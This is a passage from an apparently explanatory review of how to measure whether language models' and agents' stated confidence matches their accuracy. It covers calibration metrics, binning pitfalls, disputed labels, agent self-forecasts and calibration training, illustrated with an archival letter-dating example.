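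The score also needs a sensible baseline. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare models on four-option questions with a guesser who picks at random and always reports 25% confidence. The guesser's expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models they tested did worse. That comparison can be unfair to a model with middling accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is calibrated and twice as accurate as the guesser, but it scores worse, at 0.25. The uncertainty term is a fairer baseline because it is the score the model would get by reporting its own accuracy every time. The assistant's score of 0.222 is slightly worse than its baseline of 0.214.

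ECE isn't proper, so a forecaster can sometimes score better by misreporting probabilities they know. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities vary between one-third and two-thirds. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly will almost never report the same figure twice. If ECE compares accuracy with confidence separately for each reported figure, every group contains one event with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least one-third. But a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to zero when there are many events.

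Bins reduce this problem but don't remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the calibration measures known at the time, replacing every confidence with the average confidence never increases the error, whatever the labels are. If the assistant gave its average confidence, 0.78, for every letter, its ECE would still be 0.09, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

### How ECE goes wrong

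The 100 letters have only two confidence values, so each value formed its own bin. Usually the researcher has to choose how many bins to use and where to put their boundaries, and the choice affects the result. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) scored one model's published confidences under five binning rules, and the ECE ranged from 0.133 with 5 equal-width bins to 0.156 with 20. The published confidences did worse than two recalibrated versions under every rule, so the paper's main comparison did not depend on the choice of bins. However, Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change the ranking of methods.

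Language models make the problem worse by repeating a few round numbers, because moving a bin boundary can shift a large block of identical confidences into another bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. With ten equal bins, the rule for values exactly on a boundary determines whether an answer at 0.9 shares a bin with answers at 0.85 or with answers at 1.0. When a model uses only a few values, giving each its own bin avoids having to choose boundaries, provided each value has enough answers.

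When confidences vary continuously, researchers choose between bins of equal width and bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Both can fail if the confidences are very unevenly distributed. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, studied systems that assign codes to medical notes. Any one code applies to few notes, so most predictions for it are close to zero. Equal-width binning left several bins almost empty, while equal-count binning put nearly all the bins near zero and lumped together the predictions that the code applied. The researchers solved this by binning predictions above and below 0.5 separately, with at least five predictions in each bin where possible.

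Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the assistant had correctly dated 33, rather than 24, of the 40 letters to which it gave a confidence of 0.6. It would be underconfident by 22.5 points on those letters and overconfident by 15 points on the other 60. With two bins, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.18. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 would have a mean confidence of 0.78 and 78 right answers out of 100, so its ECE would be zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. They also construct cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their test of an image classifier, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, then found with finer bins that it was at least twice that. Henning and colleagues point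 out that pooling different medical codes can also hide errors, as pooling business and family letters did.

Using more bins pushes up the estimated ECE when the sample is small. Suppose the assistant were perfectly calibrated at 0.9 and 0.6. Of 60 letters answered at 0.9 confidence, it would rarely get exactly 54 right, and ECE counts a chance deviation in either direction as error. Over the same two groups, its ECE would average about 0.04. Smaller bins make this worse. In a bin of ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy misses 80% by about 10 points on average. Spreading 100 answers over ten such bins could therefore give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.10, more than the overconfident assistant's 0.09.

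Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and generated artificial data with a known true error. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the models researchers most want to identify. In a related simulation, detecting a true error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers, and fewer than 500 answers could reliably reveal only errors above 10 points. These thresholds assume confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model that uses only two or three values would need fewer answers. But a reported fall in ECE from 0.04 to 0.02 on a few hundred questions is probably noise.

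The bias also affects practical decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three ways of correcting each classifier's confidence, and the choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only 3 of the 10 classifiers. When they used their own estimator instead, the choice matched for 7.

None of these repairs would deal with the constant confidence of 0.69, which has no calibration error. Something close to it occurs in practice. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. With ten bins, stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068), but it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier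 score (0.171 against 0.147). Once its verbal labels were converted to probabilities, stated confidence stayed near the models' average accuracy and hardly ever exceeded 0.5. Someone who chose a signal by ECE alone would have chosen the one that was worse at finding errors. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns about the same effect and prints a calibration plot with each ECE, so readers can see whether the confidences have collapsed to a narrow range.

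### Replacing or correcting the bins

Smooth estimators avoid bin boundaries, so answers can't jump between groups when a boundary moves. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses SmoothECE, which replaces bins with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped weighting. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over nearby answers, giving the closest ones the most weight. Answers at 0.89 and 0.91 therefore count almost equally. A wide kernel can still let opposite errors cancel, as a wide bin does. SmoothECE chooses the kernel width from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it arbitrarily. Constant confidence still has an advantage, which Hartline and colleagues' proof extends to smooth measures.

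Kernel density estimators also use smoothing, to estimate how confidence and correctness vary together. Their accuracy depends heavily on the data. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one such estimator had the least bias of the seven tested when the model was perfectly calibrated, but by far the most when the simulated models had realistic errors.

Debiased estimators correct for small samples by subtracting the error expected from chance alone. Kumar and colleagues recommend a version that meteorologists developed for the squared calibration error:

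Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × [ (*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² − *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1) ]

For the 100 letters, the 0.9 group contributes 0.6 × (0.0225 − 0.0032) = 0.0116 and the 0.6 group contributes 0.4 × (0 − 0.0062) = −0.0025. The total is 0.0091, compared with 0.0135 before the correction, and its square root is 0.096 instead of 0.116. Chance alone would therefore be expected to add about a third of the uncorrected squared error. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected one needs grows in proportion to the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the corrected figure can be negative. A small negative value means the data shows no sign of miscalibration. The correction can't recover errors that have cancelled within a bin.

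Roelofs and colleagues' estimator chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two bins of equal size and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It was less biased than the debiased estimator on realistic data but more biased on perfectly calibrated models. The method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which is reasonable for image classifiers but not always for language models. Before they start reasoning, some language models are more confident on the problems they later get wrong.

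Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that removes the incentive to misreport. It places one boundary at a random point between 0 and 1, adds up *c* − *z* separately for the answers on each side, squares the two sums, adds the squares and divides by *N*². The score is the average over all boundary positions, which is 0.0081 for the 100 letters. In expectation, no report scores better than the true probabilities. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that this guarantee fails when the measure is applied directly to a model's confidence in its chosen answer, and gives a corrected version. A truthful measure of calibration doesn't measure discrimination, so a model that always reports its true average accuracy still scores well.

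For most purposes, it is best to report several measures. The Brier score avoids bins and rewards honestly reported probabilities, AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a debiased or smooth calibration error measures how closely the stated confidence matches accuracy.

### When experts dispute the right answer

All these formulas assume that *z* is known. Suppose seven of ten historians date an undated letter to the 1840s and three to the 1850s. The usual practice is to take a majority vote and mark "1840s" right. If the assistant says "1840s" with 70% confidence on many such letters, it will look underconfident by 30 points, although its confidence matches the share of historians who agree.

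Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that correcting a model's confidence using such votes can make it match annotators' actual judgements less well. They built an artificial task with three groups of items. Two groups had undisputed labels, and in the third, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. They then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the votes, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the annotators' actual judgements. The vote had turned a 70% majority into certainty, so the correction pushed the model's confidence towards 100% on the items where people disagreed. Two other standard corrections failed in the same way.

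To measure error against the annotators, Tao and colleagues draw one annotator's label at random for each item, calculate the ECE, repeat this 100 times and average the results. For the Brier score, the archivist can calculate the equivalent average exactly. With 70% confidence and seven of ten historians in agreement, the letter contributes 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and any other confidence would give a higher figure.

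The proposed remedy for the model is to fit the correction to the full spread of judgements. Across two benchmarks with real disagreements and two with simulated ones, the best method reduced error against annotators' judgements by 55–87% relative to ordinary temperature scaling. A single judgement per item worked as well as the full spread for fitting the temperature, because over many items the individual judgements reproduce the overall rate of disagreement. An archive should therefore keep each historian's judgement, not just the result of the vote. Another variant uses only vote results and infers the disagreement from the model's own confidence. Its gains varied much more, from 9% to 77%, and it depends on the model being less confident about items that people dispute.

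These experiments used classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, and treated disagreement as a property of the question. That suits questions such as whether a comment is offensive. The letter, however, has a true date, and seven out of ten historians may be right about it or may share a mistaken belief about the letter's paper. Confidence calibrated to their judgements would predict what a randomly chosen historian would say, which may differ from the chance that the date is right. When a question has a factual answer, checking a few disputed cases against outside evidence, such as a postmark, is more informative than collecting more votes.

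A simpler check is to leave out the disputed items and see whether the result changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* used labels from one language model and compared them with another's, and the two agreed on 1,028 of 1,065 items. The ECE of the published confidences was 0.138 on those items and 0.143 on all 1,065. The result therefore doesn't depend on the disputed items, but the two models could still have made the same errors on the rest.

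### What a calibration report must state

A calibration result depends on the confidence signal, the prompt and the questions as well as the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to name the confidence signal they test. For stated confidence, evaluators should report the exact wording and scale, and whether the model gave its confidence before or after reasoning. For an agent, they should also report whether the confidence is about one step or the whole task, because calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the outcome.

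How a study handles missing answers can change its result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random option at 25% confidence, since dropping refusals would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. They also run every model three times and report the standard deviation, which measures how much the score varies between runs on the same 200 questions, but not how much it would change with a different 200.

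Researchers usually use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. They draw *N* answers at random from the original *N*, allowing repeats, recalculate the measure, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For ECE, such intervals tend to be too high, because resampling adds chance variation that increases the measured error. With the 100 letters, the resampled values average about 0.115, compared with an original ECE of 0.09. Kong and colleagues warn that the interval may not even contain the original estimate.

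A report on the 100 letters could look like this. The intervals are approximate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | Stated confidence, given after the answer |
| Prompt | Full wording, with a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Questions and labels | 100 letters with legible postmarks; no refusals |
| Accuracy | 69% |
| Binning | One bin for each confidence value, two in all |
| ECE | 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.19) |
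| Brier score | 0.222 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.28); 0.214 for a constant 0.69 |
| AUROC | 0.58 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.69) |

The archivist can conclude that the assistant is overconfident when it says 90%. It was right on 75% of those letters, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%, which excludes 90%. It is still unclear whether the assistant's confidence tends to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, because the interval for AUROC includes 0.5. More labelled letters could settle this, though letters with postmarks may be easier to date than the undated ones the archivist cares about.

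## How well the stated confidence of models and agents tracks correctness

A calibration result from easy questions is a poor guide to hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. The researchers tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and committed to a set of analyses in advance by preregistering the study. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. This nine-point gap averages over much larger errors, including both overconfidence and underconfidence.

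### Hard questions and easy questions

On logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, GPT-4o's average confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 98%. These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a single kind of question.

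LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. LifeEval compares this confidence with the true probability, calculated from US government life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability averaged 9.6%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

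The models' confidence fell as tasks got harder, but not by enough. If a model's confidence didn't change with difficulty at all, its overconfidence would grow by one point for every one-point drop in the best achievable chance of success. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this, at 0.996 points. The six chat models averaged 0.73 points and the five reasoning models 0.17. The reasoning models also had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

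Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A language model acting as judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Memorization can't fully explain good calibration, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040 and the judge found strong evidence of memorization in only one of its 751 answers.

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being noisy and responding less to difficulty than accuracy does. An assistant that is underconfident about postmarked letters could therefore be overconfident about undated ones. Raising all its confidence figures to correct the first problem would make its overconfidence about undated letters worse.

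Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects, shows how large calibration error can become on very hard questions. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety first published it in early 2025, the models they tested got less than 10% right and had root-mean-square calibration errors above 80 points. On the leaderboard of 7 August 2025, 28 of the 33 entries still had errors of 70 points or more. The most accurate model got 25.3% right with an error of 50 points. Two others had nearly the same accuracy as each other, 21.6% and 20.3%, but errors of 72 and 34 points, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the size of the error.

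The way the organisers chose the questions inflates these figures. A question reached the human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. A calibrated model that gives 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions will get about 100 of them wrong, and an exam of only those 100 would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, and weaker for later models that make different mistakes. The exam is therefore good evidence that models fail to lower their confidence on questions they get wrong, but its figures don't describe their calibration in ordinary use.

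### Accurate models and calibrated models

More accurate models are often better calibrated, but ranking models by accuracy and by calibration gives different orders. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave their 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question took the same test. The table shows some of their 2026 results. Its last column gives a baseline for each row, the Brier score that the respondent would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

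| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
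| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores and ECE are weak evidence for this, because Claude Opus 4.6 has the better Brier score only before rounding, and the difference in ECE is smaller than the variation between Gemini's own runs. The last column is stronger evidence. Claude's confidence improved its score by 0.079 over a constant confidence, and Gemini's by 0.040. Gemini reached the same rounded Brier score mainly by answering more questions correctly.

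Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five models that did worse than the random guesser, but its confidence was clearly more useful than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than either baseline. It is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models are not necessarily better calibrated.

Overconfidence is no longer universal. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the supposedly unknowable facts, the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. More reasoning also seemed to help, but only between low and standard effort. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

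None of these figures isolates how well confidence ranks answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 100 trivia questions and two models from different families. After correcting errors in the answer key, they found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, far above the 0.554 that Cacioli found for the small Gemma model. But the two models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could have changed the result considerably. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning also moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

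### What models learn from calibration training

Training can make a model's confidence track correctness much better, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their chance of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing. They added a small set of trainable weights and a linear probe to each model, and fitted both to the probability that the original model gave the correct option.

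Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

The researchers then checked whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or only the consistency of the model's answers. They defined consistency as 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. Accuracy and consistency usually go together, because a competent model's most probable option is usually right. They differ when a model puts most of its probability on a wrong option. For example, if the assistant puts 97% of its probability on the 1850s for a letter from the 1840s, its consistency is high but its accuracy is almost zero.

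On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated the model's chance of being correct on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The difference seems to come from how closely each test resembled the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test used specialties separate from those in the training data, such as ophthalmology.

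Further results support this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like the training data. During training, the models learned to follow consistency early and learned their accuracy on particular kinds of question only later.

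Yax and colleagues compare the early skill to reading one's own state of mind, and the later one to learning from experience which subjects one is bad at. A model can do the first on any question, but nothing inside it distinguishes a firm false belief from a firm true one. If the archivist trained an assistant's confidence on business letters whose dates are known, that confidence would probably track whether the assistant dated other business letters correctly. On family letters, it might show only how firmly the assistant had settled on a decade, which the archivist could also learn by asking the same question repeatedly. The experiments used small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may learn more.

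### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's confidence has to cover a whole task, which may take dozens of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of confidence on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent must change several files in a real code base. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made its estimate either before the work, when it saw only the task description and the code, or afterwards, when it also saw the patch. It had no access to test results in either case.

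All three models were badly overconfident. After attempting the tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, but its actual rate was 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%. Each table cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.77, 0.53 | 0.38, 0.64 |
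| After the work | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.37, 0.55 |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.57 | 0.24, 0.64 |
| Lower of before and after | 0.32, 0.57 | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.31, 0.54 |
| Higher of before and after | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.78, 0.51 | 0.46, 0.65 |

Seeing the patch didn't help the agents tell successes from failures. The estimates they made before starting work separated the two slightly better for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the agent's confidence and distracts it from the task's difficulty.

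Taking the lower of the two estimates cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left its AUROC essentially unchanged (0.57 against 0.58). Most of the tasks failed, so almost any rule that lowers the estimates will bring them closer to the success rate. The rule made almost no difference for Gemini, whose estimates before the work averaged 99%. The higher of the two estimates was the worst calibrated for every model, but it ranked the tasks best for GPT and Claude. Choosing which patches to review first would therefore call for a different rule from estimating each patch's chance of success.

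Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the lowest ECE for every model. In one case, a patch added a field to the list fetched from a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the output. The patch failed. The instruction lowered Claude's and Gemini's confidence more on failed patches than on successful ones, though the difference could be chance, and lowered GPT's equally on both. Fitting a simple correction to known outcomes brought GPT's ordinary estimates to an ECE of 0.01, so the bug hunt wasn't needed for calibration when labels were available.

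Confidence during the work was no more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.21. But its AUROC also dropped, from 0.62 to 0.52, and its confidence fell slightly more on tasks where it eventually succeeded, so the falling confidence is not evidence that the agent realised it was in trouble.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's, so bias towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. Both models gave higher estimates to GPT's patches than to Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

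### From calibrated steps to a whole task

An alternative is to ask for confidence in each step and combine the figures. This can fail even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the assistant first transcribes a letter and then dates it, and the catalogue entry is correct only if both steps are. The assistant gets both steps right on the half of the letters that are clearly written and both wrong on the rest. It gives 50% confidence in each step for every letter, which is calibrated because each step is right half the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 25%, but half the entries are correct.

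Now suppose the assistant can transcribe only modern handwriting and can date only letters in an older script, and that the archive has equal numbers of each. Each step still succeeds half the time, so 50% is still calibrated and the product is still 25%. This time, no entry is correct. Lin and colleagues use the same argument with a coin toss in place of the handwriting, and give the general formula for two steps:

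P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the steps' success rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. The exact method multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, which in this example is 0.9 × 0.95. Separate confidences for each step don't provide the second probability.

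Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through text commands. They counted a step as correct if a planning program judged that it didn't take the agent further from the goal. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of a run without errors, but the actual rate was 62%. Over all 50 permitted steps, the calculated chance was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

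Overconfidence in individual steps is often a bigger problem than linked errors, though. If an agent gives 95% confidence on each of four independent steps and is right 80% of the time, the product of its confidences is 81% but its chance of getting all four right is 41%, so an error of 15 points per step becomes one of 40 points for the chain. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in chains of four maths or trivia questions, where ECEs of 0.16 to 0.20 for the steps grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one set of chains with measurably linked errors, overconfidence in the steps contributed about ten times as much to the overestimate as the links did. The questions were not really related, so the links might matter more in a genuine task.

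Multiplication also assumes that one wrong step makes the task fail, but many agents can recover. In about 60% of the ALFWorld runs where Qwen's agent made an error, it got back to where it had been before the first one. It still completed only 10% of those runs, because undoing the error used up its steps. Its average confidence in the action that caused the first error was 86%.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines steps without multiplying, by taking the last confidence, the lowest or the average. If an agent gives 95%, 60% and 90% on three steps, the last is 90%, the lowest 60% and the average 82%, while the product is 51%. A calibration figure for an agent therefore means little unless the evaluator names the rule. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) replaces fixed rules with a simple model fitted to features of the whole run. Lin and colleagues describe the model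 as well calibrated and able to separate successes from failures on eight benchmarks. It needs labelled runs to learn from, and because it uses the whole run, its forecast comes too late to stop a failing one.

### Checking an agent's forecast along the way

The more direct approach is to ask the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the task. Lin and colleagues propose scoring these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A trajectory is one complete run, and a checkpoint is a point at which the agent gives a forecast. The evaluator labels every checkpoint with the final outcome of its run, and so needs to know only whether each run succeeded. The evaluator then pools the checkpoints from all runs and calculates the ECE as usual, treating each checkpoint as one answer and its forecast as the confidence.

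Pooling checkpoints across steps can hide errors that change during a run. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success and succeeds in 70 of 100 runs. Fifty runs are still going at step 5, and 20 of those succeed. If the evaluator uses steps 1 and 5 as checkpoints, 90 of the 150 checkpoints, or 60%, belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero. But the agent was underconfident by 10 points at step 1 and overconfident by 20 at step 5, when a supervisor might have wanted to intervene. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step.

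In the researchers' own test, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by looking up articles, with at most six steps per question. Its TC-ECE was 0.125. It was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 at the sixth. A standard correction fitted to all the checkpoints together reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the calibration error at late steps almost unchanged. In August 2026, the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered more questions correctly (72% compared with 66%), but its TC-ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. Only 13 of its checkpoints came late in a run, so the size of its calibration error at late steps is uncertain.

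A forecast is also useful only if it adds to what a supervisor already knows. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones to continue until the 50-step limit, so the step number alone helps predict success. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts success from the step number and compared its predictions with the agents' forecasts.

| Agent and task | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
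|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, looking up articles | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On the household tasks, the step number was clearly better than the models' forecasts on both measures. Llama's forecasts ranked checkpoints worse than chance. Correcting them brought their TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by making them nearly constant. On the article questions, the differences for Qwen were too small to be conclusive. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did, since most runs were short and of similar length, but the forecasts were much worse calibrated.

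The comparison slightly favours the step-number baseline, because the researchers fitted it to labelled runs but did not adjust the agents' forecasts. It also depends on using only what a supervisor could know at the time. Adding each run's final length makes the baseline look much stronger, but that length is unknown until the run ends. Because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome, an evaluator should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, as Lin and colleagues do.

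An agent's confidence in its next action can't replace its forecast for the whole task. Late in the household runs, both agents were underconfident about their individual steps and overconfident that they would eventually succeed.

### Training agents on the final outcome

Most reinforcement learning for calibration rewards confidence in a single answer. A well-known example is RLCR (Damani et al., 2025), which uses a reward based on the Brier score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. The agent attempts each task six times and gives a confidence at every step. Training gives each confidence *c* a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if that attempt ultimately succeeds and 0 if it fails.

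Four versions of this training reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent in ALFWorld from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that gain came from learning that success is rare. The agent completed about 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful ones. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always forecasting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

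The evidence for better discrimination comes from the first three steps, where the step number reveals almost nothing about the outcome. AUROC in these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format showed no such gain. The training didn't reduce the share of tasks the agent completed.

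Hathidara also compared attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. In ALFWorld, this comparison showed no clear improvement. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a task were going wrong. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training improved results on this comparison, but only in the first few steps. Such an agent could help the archivist decide which letters to leave for a human expert, but it would be less help in choosing between two runs that dated the same letter differently.

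## Why a calibrated score is not enough to trust an answer

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means that confidence matches accuracy on average over one set of answers. This isn't enough to justify relying on a particular answer, because the match may not hold for that kind of question, for a different set of questions, or for a different wording. Even when the confidence is accurate, whether the answer is safe to use also depends on the consequences of a mistake.

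### Groups hidden in the average

An average can hide differences between groups, as it did with the business and family letters. Suppose the assistant dates 100 English letters and 100 German letters, all with 80% confidence, and gets 95 of the English dates and 65 of the German dates right. The ECE is zero because 160 of the 200 dates, or 80%, are right, but the confidence is 15 points too low for the English letters and 15 points too high for the German ones.

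A score of 95% for English letters and 65% for German ones would also have an ECE of zero. It would improve the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375 and AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73, but an archivist who has only the first score can't tell what it leaves out. The archivist can check directly by comparing confidence with accuracy in each group, but only for groups they have thought of and with enough labels in each. With all 100 German letters labelled, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 55% to 74% and excludes 80%. With only 20 labelled and 13 of them right, it runs from about 43% to 82%, which includes 80%, so the archivist could miss the problem.

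In the extreme case, each question is its own group. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has a random difficulty *d* between 0 and 1, and each of its answers has a 1 − *d* probability of being right. One simulated predictor ignores the answer and always gives a confidence of 1 − *d*. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, which would look excellent in a calibration report. The archivist could use such a score to find the letters that are hard to date. But if the assistant dated the same letter to the 1840s in one run and the 1850s in another, both dates would get the same confidence.

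### A different set of questions

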